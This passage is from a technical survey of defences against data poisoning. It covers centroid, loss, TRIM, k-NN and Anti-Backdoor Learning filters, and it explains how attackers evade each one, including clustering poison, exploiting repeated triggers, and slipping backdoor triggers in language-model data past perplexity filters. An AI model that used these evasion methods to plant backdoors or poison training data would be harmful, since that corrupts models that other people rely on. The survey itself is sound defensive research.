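In the earlier example, the centroids are at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and the classes have equal numbers of clean examples. An attacker with a poisoned fraction of 30% labels all the poison positive, which makes that class 60% larger, and places it at (−2, 2.6), directly above the negative centroid. The poison pulls the positive centroid from (2, 0) to about (0.5, 0.98). This tilts the line between the centroids about 21 degrees from horizontal, and the slab turns with it.

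| Centroids used to score the poison | Sphere score (limit 3) | Slab score (limit 10) |
|---|---|---|
| True centroids | 4.8 | 16 |
| Computed with 30% poison | 2.98 | 4.7 |
| Computed with 5% poison | 4.3 | 12.7 |

The poison fails both tests by a wide margin when the true centroids are used, but passes both when the centroids are computed from the poisoned data. This is partly because the poison pulls the centroid closer to itself and partly because it rotates the slab. If the attacker put the same amount of poison at (−2, 0), the slab would not rotate and the slab score would be 6.3. A defender who had tightened the slab limit to 5 would catch that poison but miss the poison at (−2, 2.6).

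With 5% poison, the attacker can't move the centroid far enough, so both filters still remove these examples. The experiments agreed with this: Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify the two image sets up to a poisoned fraction of 5%, with a training loss of at most 0.12 on MNIST-1-7. The certificate doesn't extend to other data, and Koh and colleagues later evaded this kind of filter on spam data with 3% poison.

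The analysis is also less rigorous when the centroids depend on the poison. Putting all the poison at one point is no longer the attacker's best strategy, because some of it may serve only to shift a centroid. Steinhardt and colleagues showed that four locations are enough, two in each class. In each class, one group of examples has a positive loss and pushes the model directly, while the other fits the model well and can be used to move the centroid. They could compute the best locations for a given split of the poison among the four, but they sampled the splits at random and may have missed the most damaging one. The 5% certificate is therefore a numerical estimate and not a strict proof.

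A defender can sometimes avoid relying on the centroid that the poison has shifted. The *Beta Poisoning* attack places examples near the centre of one class and gives them the label of the other, which moves the other class's centroid. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a filter that measures distances to the first class's centroid and treats examples as suspicious if they lie too close to it. This works as long as the attacker poisons a single class and the defender knows which one. Poisoning both classes would move both centroids.

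### Filtering a stream of examples

Many systems train on a stream of data instead of a fixed data set. A malware detector, for example, might update its model with each new sample. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, studied how well filters work in this setting. They assumed that the defender computes the centroids from a clean starting set, so the attacker can't rotate the slab.

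Their model is logistic regression, a linear classifier with a smoother loss than the hinge loss. When an example (x, y) passes the filter, the learner updates the weights to

θ + η · y·x / (1 + exp(y·θᵀx))

where η sets the size of the steps. Each accepted example pushes the weights in the direction y·x, and pushes harder the worse the model currently fits it. The attacker has a target model in mind, such as one that gives the opposite answer every time, and inserts examples to steer the weights towards it.

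Wang and colleagues identify an easy regime and a hard regime for the attacker. In the easy regime, a simple attack that always pushes straight towards the target reaches it, and the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. In the hard regime, no attack reaches the target, however many examples the attacker sends.

If a filter accepts examples near the origin, where all features are zero, the attacker can send small examples pointing in any direction and steer the weights freely. A filter that only limits the overall size of the features always accepts the origin, so it always allows this. The sphere defence accepts the origin when its radius exceeds the distance from the origin to the nearer centroid, and the slab defence accepts it when the origin scores below the limit for either class.

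In the two-feature example, the origin is at distance 2 from each centroid and has a slab score of 8, so a radius of 3 and a slab limit of 10 both leave the attacker in the easy regime. Lowering the slab limit to 7 means that every accepted positive example must have a first feature of at least 0.25, and every accepted negative example must have one of at most −0.25. In both cases the update increases the first weight, so an attacker who wants to make that weight negative cannot lower it at all.

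The sphere could do the same with a radius below 2, which may be practical with two features. With 10,000 features and centroids 4 from the origin, the radius has to be about 100 to keep ordinary examples, so the sphere easily contains the origin. The slab avoids this because its limit doesn't have to grow with the number of features.

Experiments on four data sets agreed with this. The slab defence could keep 70% to 80% of the clean examples and still leave the attacker in the hard regime, a larger share than either of the other filters could keep. The boundaries between regimes were not always where the theory predicted, partly because a strict filter slows even a successful attack and the attackers could use at most 200 examples.

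Reaching a target model at the end of the stream is one goal. A more realistic attacker controls only certain positions in the stream, doesn't know what is coming, and wants the model to make mistakes throughout. Success then depends on whether the attacker can spoil the model faster than clean examples repair it. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two artificial tasks, both protected only by a limit on the size of the features, in which the attacker adds one poisoned example for every ten clean ones:

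- In the easier task there is one feature, equal to 1 or −1, and the label is its sign. Every clean example contains all there is to learn. The attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples.
- In the harder task there are 10,000 features, and each clean example has a value for only one of them. The attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples.

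In the harder task, a clean example corrects one weight, while a poisoned example can push all 10,000 weights slightly in the wrong direction. On average, about 1,000 poisoned examples arrive between two clean examples of the same feature.

The real data sets varied in the same way when the attacker poisoned a tenth of the stream. All the filters did best on a breast cancer data set with nine features and worst on IMDB, where weak filters let the attacker cause more errors than there were poisoned examples. The slab defence was the most effective on every data set. On IMDB the sphere defence did no better than the simple limit on size, even though Wang and colleagues had condensed the reviews to 100 features.

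Across the thresholds tested, error was usually lowest when the filter kept 70% or 90% of the clean examples. Stricter filters left the model too little clean data, and looser ones let the poison take effect too quickly.

The certificates of Steinhardt and colleagues assume that an attacker chooses all the poison before training starts, so they do not cover streaming data. Bose and Lessard (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, point out that most later certificates make the same assumption. An attacker who watches training can respond to what the model has learned so far, and may do much more damage. Bose and Lessard compute bounds for this kind of attacker and use them to design more robust learning algorithms. Their motivating case is training large models on feedback from users who may be untrustworthy.

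### Which data sets resist poisoning

The results on MNIST-1-7 and IMDB differed so much that the data seems to matter at least as much as the filter. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, tried to explain the difference. They ran four of the strongest known attacks on linear classifiers with no filter. The attacks did about the same damage on any one data set, but the damage varied greatly between data sets.

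One study measured three quantities along the direction of the clean model's weights. Separation is the distance between the class averages, spread is the standard deviation within the classes, and constraint size is the length of the region in which the attacker may place poison. When separation is large and spread is small, few examples lie near the boundary, so the attacker has to move the boundary a long way to cause many errors. A small constraint size limits how much each poisoned example can shift the boundary.

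The table gives their results for a linear classifier trained with hinge loss. Adult is a set of census records, Enron is a collection of spam and ordinary email, and the numbers after MNIST are the two digits the model has to distinguish.

| Data set | Test error without poison | Points added by 3% poison | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ constraint size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
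| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Accuracy fell least on the data sets with the highest ratios. Test error before the attack poorly predicts the damage. On Adult, for example, the model's error is already high, and poison raises it only slightly. When Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of Enron messages closest to the boundary, error without poison fell to 0.2%, but the attack still raised error by 33 percentage points.

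Adult fits the pattern only because the ratios in the table leave out test examples that the clean model gets wrong. With those included, Adult's ratio of separation to spread falls from 9.65 to 1.45, not far from Enron's. Suya and colleagues argue for using only correctly classified examples, since only those can become new errors. This is reasonable, but the choice also makes the explanation fit better.

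For a simplified case with one feature and normally distributed classes, the best possible attack can be worked out exactly. The attacker puts all the poison at the two ends of the permitted range, with the wrong label at each end. If there is enough poison and the range is wide enough, the attack completely reverses the model's predictions. Otherwise it can only shift the boundary. Both effects are harder to achieve when the classes are further apart relative to their spread. For real data, the evidence is limited to correlations and an upper bound of the same form as U(θ).

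Some smaller experiments suggest that the relationship is causal. Allowing pixels in the poisoned MNIST 1–7 images to be up to ten times as bright as real ones, while leaving the clean data unchanged, raised the damage done by 3% poison from 2.4 to 15.6 points. Replacing examples far from the boundary with copies of examples close to it raised the damage to 8.1 points.

The sphere and slab defences reduce the constraint size and leave the separation and spread of the data almost unchanged. Suya and colleagues measured the effect on three data sets.

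| Data set and poisoned fraction | No poison, no filter | No poison, with filter | Poison, no filter | Poison, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7, 10% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 8.9% | 3.4% |
| Dogfish, 3% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 9.5% | 5.5% |
| Enron, 3% | 2.9% | 3.2% | 34.8% | 28.8% |

The filters helped in all three cases, but least on Enron, where the defender needed them most. On Enron they cut the constraint size to about a tenth, but the attack still worked because the classes overlap so much. On MNIST 1–7 the filters doubled the error when there was no poison. The best attacks with 3% poison raise an undefended model's error to only 3.6%, so a defender who expects no more than 3% poison would gain very little from filtering.

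Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, dismissed both filters as not viable because they had failed on IMDB. For classification, that conclusion is too broad, given the results on images. The filters still don't suit regression, because regression data has no classes and therefore no class centroids.

A defender who can't shrink the constraint size enough can try to increase the separation between the classes. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish trucks from ships, using features from image networks of varying quality. The better the network, the further apart the classes were and the less damage the poison did. The pattern mostly held when the networks had been trained without images of trucks or ships. This approach requires a feature network free of poison, so the defender still has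 to trust some data, though perhaps not data for the same task.

"Resistant" here means resistant to the attacks found so far. For undefended MNIST 1–7 with 3% poison, the best known attack reaches an error of 3.6%, but the upper bound is 20.1%. For Dogfish the figures are 8.7% and 34.9%. Suya and colleagues suspect that the true limits lie well below the bounds. They also noticed that some attacks on Enron did worse with more poison, which an optimal attack never would, so the known attacks can still be improved.

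Good separation is also less reassuring against a targeted attack, where overall error can stay low. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who can only change labels. They define a data set's robustness for one test input as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits all the training labels and also gives that input the label the attacker wants. Computing this number exactly is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on large data sets, and they compute lower and upper bounds instead.

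On 15 public data sets, average robustness was as low as 3%. In one set of several thousand handwritten digits, relabelling two 0s as 4s was enough to let a classifier read another 0 as a 4. The definition requires only that such a classifier exists, so ordinary training might not find it. Gupta and colleagues did not test filters either. The slab defence might well catch a 0 labelled 4, because it would compare the image with the centroid of the 4s, but it would have to catch those two examples among thousands.

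## The loss defence: removing examples the model fits badly

In the loss defence, the defender fits a model to all the data and removes the examples the model fits worst. The direction used to judge examples therefore comes from training, whereas the slab defence sets it beforehand as the line between the class centroids. The loss defence takes one extra training run, while RONI needs thousands, and it works for any model with a training loss, including regression models and neural networks.

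The loss defence can fail because the model that scores the examples was also trained on the poisoned ones. A single mislabelled example usually gets a high loss, but the model can learn to fit a large enough group of similar poisoned examples. In neural networks, backdoor examples can even have a lower loss than clean ones.

### The procedure

The loss defence follows the usual four steps of a filter. The detector is a model trained on the whole training set, poison included, and the anomaly score is each example's loss under that model:

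score(x, y) = ℓ(θ̂; x, y)

where ℓ is the loss and θ̂ is the set of weights that minimises the average loss over all the data. After removing the examples with the highest scores, the defender trains a new model on the rest.

For a linear classifier, the loss is close to the slab score with a learned direction, as Koh and colleagues point out. If an example labelled positive has a hinge loss above zero, that loss is 1 − θᵀx, so ranking such examples by loss is the same as ranking them by their position along the weight vector θ. The slab defence also removes examples that lie too far out on the correct side, whereas the loss defence keeps them because their hinge loss is zero.

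### Why mislabelled examples stand out

If an attacker relabels a copy of a legitimate email as spam, the copy usually lies on the wrong side of the decision boundary and has a high hinge loss. Fitting the copy better would worsen the fit to the many clean messages that use the same words, so its loss stays high after training.

An isolated example with unusual features also tends to get a high loss, because giving weight to a feature that only one example uses barely lowers the average loss. Regularisation, which penalises large weights, also discourages it.

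*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* measured a quantity closely related to the loss: the size of the gradient, or how strongly an example changes the weights during training. The researchers took 10,800 images of dresses and coats and added 100 images of a dress with a coat laid over it, all labelled as dresses. The poisoned images had larger gradients than the clean ones. The gap was wider when the researchers retrained a network that had already learned the clean data, because the network had little left to learn from the clean images. A defender adding new data to a clean model may therefore do better to score the new examples with that model before training on them.

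### When the poison repeats itself

Suppose a training set has n = 10,000 examples, and m of them are poisoned. The poisoned examples are labelled positive and contain a feature, with value 1, that occurs nowhere else. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that they contain nothing else the model uses. The weight θ on this feature then depends only on the poison, and training chooses it to minimise

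(λ/2)·θ² + (m/n)·max(0, 1 − θ)

The first term is the regularisation penalty, with strength λ, and the second is the poisoned examples' share of the average hinge loss. While θ is below 1, raising it slightly adds λθ to the penalty and saves m/n in loss for each unit of increase. The two balance at θ = m/(nλ). Above 1 there is no loss left to save, so

θ = min(1, m/(nλ))

| Poisoned examples with the feature | Loss of each, λ = 0.01 | Loss of each, λ = 0.1 |
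|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

With λ = 0.01, a single poisoned example has almost the highest loss possible in this setup. A hundred poisoned examples, which make up only 1% of the data, have zero loss, so the filter can't detect them. But with those hundred in the training data, the model gives the feature a weight of 1. A future input that would have scored −0.8 then scores +0.2 if it contains the feature, and the model misclassifies it.

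Poison that contradicts the clean data needs more copies. If the other features of each poisoned example give it a score of −1, and the weights on those features stay fixed, θ has to reach 2 before the loss reaches zero. That takes 200 copies, or 2% of the data.

The defender could remedy this by computing the scores with a more strongly regularised model, as in the last column. At λ = 0.1, the hundred poisoned examples have a loss of 0.9 each and may well be removed. However, a hundred clean examples that share a feature found nowhere else would look exactly the same, so the defender would also lose rare but genuine cases. Using the stronger penalty in the final model as well could make that model easier to poison. Koh and colleagues found that more regularisation can have this effect because the model becomes less able to fit the small share of poisoned points.

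On the Enron emails, the loss defence reduced the test error an attacker could cause by a few percentage points when the attack placed nearly identical poisoned examples together. This was partly luck, because the attack first computes fractional word counts and then rounds them at random. A count of 0.01 occasionally becomes 1, and if the model gives that word a large weight, the example's loss jumps and the filter removes it. An attacker can also first choose a model that gives the poisoned examples low loss, then build the examples so that training produces that model.

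### TRIM: refitting on the best-fitted examples

If poison distorts the scoring model, one response is to remove the worst examples, fit the model again, and use the better model to score everything afresh. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski and colleagues proposed a defence of this kind for regression, called TRIM. It assumes that the defender knows n, the number of clean examples:

1. Pick n examples at random from the full set and fit a model to them.
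2. Compute the error of that model on every example, including those left out.
3. Keep the n examples with the smallest errors and fit a new model to them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops changing.

The main difference from the plain loss defence is that an example removed in one round can return in the next. Suppose the model predicts a single number, the average of its training data. The clean values are 6, 10, 10, 10 and 10, with an average of 9.2, and an attacker adds 17 and 30. For simplicity, the first fit uses all seven values, which gives about 13.3. The two values furthest from it are 30 and 6, so the first round removes one poisoned value and one clean one. The remaining values average 11.4, which is where the plain loss defence would stop. But 17 is further from 11.4 than 6 is, so the second round removes 17 and 30, restores the 6, and recovers the clean average of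 9.2.

The procedure can also get stuck. If the attacker adds 15 instead of 17, the first round again removes 30 and 6, and the rest average 11. The 6 is 5 away from that average and the 15 is 4 away, so every later round makes the same choice. The five clean values have a lower total squared error, 12.8 instead of 20, but TRIM can't reach them from this starting point.

Jagielski and colleagues prove a guarantee for the best possible choice of n examples. In terms of the poisoned fraction ε, the argument is short for a model without regularisation:

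1. The n clean examples are one of the sets the defence could choose, so the best set has a total squared error no higher than theirs.
2. At most εn of the chosen examples are poisoned, so at least (1 − ε)n are clean.
3. The total error on those clean examples is therefore at most that of the original clean model on all n. Dividing by (1 − ε)n shows that their average error is at most 1/(1 − ε) times the original.

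For ε = 20%, the factor is 1.25. The proof makes no assumption about how the attacker chose the poison, but it covers only some of the clean examples. The model may fit the other εn badly, and if those are the patients with a rare condition, for example, the poor fit would not be visible in the average. The guarantee also applies only to the best set, and the procedure may stop at a worse one.

### Results in regression

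The researchers tested TRIM on data about loans, house prices and doses of the blood thinner warfarin, with poison making up 4% to 20% of the training set. Their attacks multiplied the mean squared error of undefended models by up to 155.7. When poison made up 20% of the warfarin training set, the doses recommended by one type of model changed by more than 139% for half of the patients.

TRIM kept the error within 1% of that of a model trained on clean data. In one test on the house prices, the error was 6.42% lower than the clean model's, presumably because some clean examples were unhelpful too. TRIM took 0.02 seconds on the house data, compared with 15.69 seconds for RONI. Older methods from robust statistics did much worse because they were designed for random errors, and the attackers chose points whose features looked ordinary.

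These attacks were designed to damage an undefended model, so they provide little evidence of how TRIM would perform against an attacker who expects it. *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020) presents an attack on linear regression that outperforms the earlier ones, so the 1% figure may not hold against newer attacks.

### Guessing how much to trim

TRIM needs the number of poisoned examples, which a defender rarely knows. In the tests above, the researchers supplied the true number. Müller and colleagues object in their study of regression that this makes the evaluation unrealistic. They poisoned 4% of the training data and found that error on new data rose when the estimate given to TRIM was either too low or too high.

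Suppose a training set has 10,000 clean examples and 400 poisoned ones, so the poison equals 4% of the clean data. A defender who guesses 2% removes 204 examples, so at least 196 poisoned ones remain. A defender who guesses 14% removes 1,277, of which at least 877 are clean.

Held-out data may contain poison too, so comparing guesses at the amount of poison on it isn't a reliable way to choose one. Müller and colleagues use the training loss instead. Their method, iTrim, runs TRIM with increasing guesses and records the loss on the examples TRIM keeps. While poison remains, each increase removes some very badly fitted points and the loss falls steeply. Once the poison is gone, the loss barely changes. iTrim stops at the first guess that lowers the loss by less than a set threshold compared with the previous guess. They set the threshold at 0.001, for data scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and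 found that values from 0.0001 to 0.05 worked about equally well.

iTrim consistently gave lower error than TRIM on 26 data sets when both methods were allowed to assume up to 14% poison. Its advantage was largest when the true amount was far below 14%. On the warfarin data, 2% poison raised the median error of seven kinds of model from 8.49 to 11.07, and iTrim brought it back to 8.51. An average run took 1.6 minutes.

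The attack in these tests favours the method, however. It takes real examples with extreme values and moves each value to the opposite end of the permitted range, so the poisoned points have very large errors and the training loss drops abruptly when the defender removes them. With subtler poison, the loss would fall more gradually, and the defender might not be able to tell when to stop removing examples.

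### Trimming neural networks

*Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (Shen and Sanghavi, 2018) applies the same idea to neural networks. Finding the subset with the lowest loss is intractable in general, so this method also alternates between selecting the examples the model fits best and training on them.

They expected this to work because networks seemed to learn clean data first. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, after corrupting 40% of the labels. In the early epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the network was more accurate on the correctly labelled images than on the mislabelled ones. A defender can therefore use this difference by scoring the examples early, before the network has memorised everything.

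For a family of simpler models that includes linear regression, Shen and Sanghavi prove that the distance between the learned weights and the true weights at least halves in every round, until it reaches a level set by the noise in the data. The proof assumes that there is enough clean data, that the defender keeps a smaller share of the examples than the share that is clean, and that the attacker corrupts only the outputs. It does not cover attackers who can also choose the inputs, as most poisoners can.

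Shen and Sanghavi also found that, early in training, the model fit clean data better than the 250 backdoor images in CIFAR-10. Three years later, another group reported that models fit backdoor images better at that stage.

### Backdoor examples with unusually low loss

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images with each of nine backdoor attacks and tracked the average loss of the poisoned and clean images separately. In all nine cases, the loss of the poisoned images fell much faster than that of the clean images in the first few epochs. For six of the attacks, the poisoned images' loss was almost zero after two epochs.

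The repeated-feature example helps to explain this, because the trigger is a repeated feature that always comes with the same label. Recognising a small grid in the corner of an image is much easier than telling cats from dogs, so a network can reduce its loss quickly by learning the trigger. A defender who removes the examples with the highest loss would then discard clean images and leave the poison in place.

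The amount of poison probably accounts for much of the disagreement with Shen and Sanghavi. Their 250 images were 0.5% of the training set, while Li and colleagues poisoned 10%. Li and colleagues also found that the loss on one attack's images fell faster at 10% poison than at 5% or 1%. In the linear example, too, the loss is high with a few copies and zero with many. Li and colleagues also point out that Shen and Sanghavi's experiment covered only a simple kind of attack.

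The poisoned images in the dress and coat experiment produced large gradients, but they could still have a low loss later. An example that changes the weights a lot may be one that the network is about to learn.

*Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) tracks how the loss on backdoor examples falls as a model gradually learns them, and uses the slope of that curve to measure how vulnerable the model is. In the linear example with λ = 0.01, the loss falls by 0.01 with each added copy until it reaches zero, while with λ = 0.1 it falls a tenth as fast.

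### Anti-Backdoor Learning

Li and colleagues found that reversing the filter, to remove the examples with the lowest loss, doesn't work well. Some poisoned images keep a high loss even when the average loss of the poisoned images is low, and certain attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. After long training, many clean images also have a low loss. After 20 epochs, only 26% of the 500 images with the lowest loss were poisoned, compared with the 10% expected from a random selection.

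Their defence first widens the gap between the losses of clean and poisoned images. Whenever an example's loss drops below 0.5, training pushes it back up. Clean examples then tend to stay near 0.5, but the network learns the backdoor so quickly that the loss of the poisoned images falls below that level anyway. With this change, the 500 images with the lowest loss were all poisoned, though the researchers measured this only for a simple attack.

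But 500 images are only a tenth of the poison. The table shows the results of removing the isolated images and retraining, and of using them in another way.

| Defence on CIFAR-10 with 10% poison | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 85.4% |
| Remove 1% of the images and retrain | 100% | 85.2% |
| Remove 20% of the images and retrain | 11.2% | 86.0% |
| Isolate 1% and unlearn | 3.0% | 86.1% |

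Removing 1% of the images achieved nothing, even though all 500 were poisoned, because the remaining 4,500 poisoned images were more than enough to create the backdoor. Removing 20% nearly worked, but it discarded at least 5,000 of the 45,000 clean images. In the last row, the defender keeps the isolated images and trains the network to get them wrong. Since all the poisoned images share a trigger and a label, unlearning the connection between the two on 500 images weakens it for the rest. Anti-Backdoor Learning is therefore only partly a filter, since it uses the loss score to find a small sample of poisoned images and relies mainly on unlearning to remove the backdoor.

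Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the method reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%. It did worst against an attack that blends features of ordinary images into a trigger, which still succeeded 30% of the time. When the training data contained no poison, the method lowered accuracy from 89.1% to 88.4%, so a defender loses little accuracy by using it as a precaution.

Li and colleagues argue that attackers can't easily avoid the low loss, because a trigger that is hard to learn makes a weak attack. In their own experiments, however, two of the attacks whose loss fell more slowly still succeeded more than 99% of the time without a defence, although Anti-Backdoor Learning stopped both. The researchers concede that an attacker might deliberately keep the loss high, but they knew of no way to do this without controlling the training and left the question open.

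An attacker might also aim for a moderate loss. In the linear example, fifty copies have a loss of 0.5 each and still give the feature half of its full weight. That loss may be too low for a filter that removes high-loss examples and too high for one that removes low-loss examples.

*Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (2023) describes several later defences that look for signs other than loss. One multiplies the pixel values of an image and checks whether the prediction stays the same, which it tends to do for poisoned images. Another corrupts the image in various ways and compares how the predictions change, since a poisoned model's predictions change consistently on clean images and erratically on those with a trigger. A third compares the network's internal features at the layer where poisoned and clean examples differ most. These tests don't depend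 on how fast the network learned an example, so an attacker who controls the loss would still have to pass them.

### Loss and perplexity in text

The loss score has two versions for language models. A defender who fine-tunes a model on instructions and answers can train it on the data and remove the examples whose answers have the highest loss. A defender with a large collection of raw text can instead score it with an existing model and remove the text that the model predicts worst. This is usually measured by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token (a token is a word or part of one). If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20.

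Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of the first version in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. They showed that as few as 100 poisoned examples could make a model treat a chosen phrase as negative across many tasks it had not been trained on. Filtering the data gave only moderate protection and reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs. One would expect this from the repeated-feature example, since the poisoned examples all connect the same phrase with the same kind of answer.

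Perplexity from a separate model avoids that problem, provided the separate model has not learned from the poison. But it measures only how unusual a text is, and a short trigger hardly changes that in a long text. For example, a text of 100 tokens might have a perplexity of 20. If an attacker replaces one token with another to which the model gives a probability of one in a million, and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to about 22, well within the normal range. In a text of ten tokens, the same change raises it to 59. Scoring short passages separately would make the trigger easier to find, but perplexity also varies more between short passages of clean text.

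Poison written in ordinary sentences may not raise the perplexity at all, because a false statement in fluent prose can be as predictable as a true one. Unpoisoned source code, tables, dialect and text in languages the scoring model handles poorly can all have a high perplexity.

The filter can remove a lot of clean text because poison is so rare. Suppose a collection of a million documents contains 200 poisoned ones, and the defender removes the 5% with the highest perplexity. Even if the filter catches 90% of the poison, it removes 180 poisoned documents and 49,820 clean ones, and 20 poisoned documents remain. Whether the filter is worth using depends on how many poisoned documents the attack needs and how much the model would have learned from the unusual text that the filter removed.

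## k-NN defences: comparing each example with its neighbours

The loss defence scores every example with a single model trained on all the data, including the poison. A k-NN defence compares each example only with its k nearest neighbours, the k training examples closest to it. Only poison among those neighbours can affect the result, but it can change the result completely.

Three different methods are called k-NN defences. The first removes examples that lie far from their neighbours, and the second changes labels that disagree with the neighbours' labels. The third, Deep k-NN, removes examples whose labels disagree with their neighbours' labels, and it measures distance between a neural network's internal representations of the examples. All three can fail when an attacker places enough poisoned examples close together, and the number needed depends on k.

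### Removing isolated examples

In the version Koh and colleagues tested, an example's anomaly score is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, with k = 5. The score doesn't depend on the label, so the filter can only catch poison with unusual features. If an attacker relabels an ordinary legitimate email as spam, it still lies among similar emails and gets a low score.

The filter also assumes that poisoned examples lie apart from one another. Suppose clean examples are typically about 1 away from their fifth-nearest neighbour, and an attacker puts poison at a single point 10 away from the nearest clean example. An example doesn't count as its own neighbour.

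| Poisoned examples at the point | Anomaly score of each |
|---|---|
| 1 | at least 10 |
| 5 | 10 |
| 6 | 0 |

With five poisoned examples, each has only four others at distance zero, so its fifth-nearest neighbour is a clean example 10 away. With six, each has five neighbours at distance zero. All six then look more normal than any clean example, so no threshold can remove them without first removing nearly everything else. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but Koh and colleagues point out that the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy. If the copies lie 0.1 apart, they still score far below the clean examples.

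An attacker needs a larger cluster to evade a defence with a larger k. If the attacker adds 300 poisoned examples at one point, the defender needs a k of at least 300 for each example's kth-nearest neighbour to lie outside the cluster. But a genuine group of 200 unusual emails, such as newsletters in another language, would then get high scores too, because each email's 300th-nearest neighbour lies outside the group. Koh and colleagues prove that clustering the poison doesn't weaken the attack, at least against common linear classifiers.

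With many features, this filter has the same weakness as the sphere defence, and an attacker may not need a cluster to exploit it. Suppose a class has 10,000 examples and 10,000 independent features, each following a normal distribution with a variance of 1. A typical example is about 139 away from its fifth-nearest neighbour. An attacker could set every feature of a poisoned example to the class average, then move one of them by 95. The poisoned example would be only about 135 away from its fifth-nearest neighbour, so the filter would keep it despite the extreme value.

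### Correcting suspicious labels

Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, consider an attacker who can change labels but not features. Their method keeps every example and corrects the labels:

1. For each example, find its k nearest neighbours.
2. Find the most common label among them, and the share of neighbours that carry it.
3. If that share is at least η, a threshold between 0.5 and 1, give the example that label. Otherwise leave it alone.
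4. Repeat the whole pass, if desired, until no more labels change.

With k = 10 and η = 0.6, an email labelled as spam becomes legitimate if nine of its ten nearest neighbours are legitimate.

The method assumes that clean examples close to each other usually have the same label. This tends to be true far from the boundary between the classes. Paudice and colleagues expect an attacker to change labels in those areas, because those changes do the most damage. Where the classes overlap, the method will wrongly relabel some clean examples, but the researchers expect these errors to affect both classes about equally and so do little harm.

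They tested it on tumour measurements, handwritten 1s and 7s, and spam, with only 100 training examples for each. The attacker repeatedly flipped whichever label most increased a linear classifier's error. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the error by 2.8 on the tumour data, 6.0 on the digits and 4.5 on the spam. Relabelling brought the error back to about its no-attack level on the tumour and spam data, and to slightly above it on the digits. With no attack, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse.

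The defender chose k using 100 trusted examples. A larger k worked better when there was a lot of poison, and a smaller one when there was little or none. The threshold η mattered more, because a high value left many of the flipped labels in place.

Müller and colleagues tested the same check on seven data sets with 10% poison, but rejected suspicious examples instead of relabelling them. Their attacker changed each poisoned example's label and then adjusted its features to do more damage. On average, the check missed about 18% of the poison, and the clean examples it rejected made up 3.1% of the training data. Their loss-based method missed about 22% of the poison but rejected half as many clean examples.

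Overlap between the classes is a more likely cause of the k-NN check's weaknesses than the large number of features, which Müller and colleagues blame. The check did worst on a spam data set with 57 features, where it missed half of the poison, and much better on image sets with 784. Even without poison, the model classified only 88% of the spam data correctly, which suggests that the classes overlap.

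Relabelling can also add wrong labels to the training data, which removal can't do. Suppose k is 5, η is 0.5, and an attacker relabels as spam six legitimate emails that are one another's nearest neighbours. Each of the six has five neighbours labelled spam, so it keeps the wrong label. If a clean email nearby has three of the six among its five nearest neighbours, the defence relabels that email as spam too. A second pass could spread the wrong label further. Paudice and colleagues left attacks with coordinated points to future work.

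### Voting inside a neural network

Comparing pixels reveals little about clean-label poison, because the attacker barely changes the images. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore compare the images' representations in the last layer before a network's output. If the attacker wants the model to classify a particular frog as a ship, the poisoned images are pictures of ships whose representations lie close to that frog's, so their neighbours are mostly frogs.

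The defender runs every training image through the network, finds its k nearest neighbours by straight-line distance in the network's feature space, and removes the image if its label isn't the most common one among them. An image whose label ties for most common stays. The defence relies on clean labels being mostly correct, on the network grouping images by class, and on poisoned images being harmful only if their features lie among those of the target's class.

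Peri and colleagues tested two attacks on CIFAR-10. Feature collision moves each poisoned image as close as possible to the target in feature space, and they tested 16 sets of 50 such images. Convex polytope surrounds the target with poisoned images, and they tested 102 sets of five. In the convex polytope test, the defender had already trained a network on 48,000 clean images and was fine-tuning it on 500 more, 50 in each class. They repeated this test with eight kinds of network and counted only the sets of poisoned images that worked without a defence.

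| Attack | Filter | Poisoned images removed | Clean images removed | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Deep k-NN, k = 5,000 | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 100% |
| Feature collision | Distance from class centroid | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 50% |
| Feature collision | Random removal | 84 of 800 | 10% | 12.5% |
| Convex polytope | Deep k-NN, k = 50 | 510 of 510 | 4.3% | 100% |
| Convex polytope | Distance from class centroid | 509 of 510 | 9.1% | 99% |
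| Convex polytope | Random removal | 47 of 510 | 10% | 33% |

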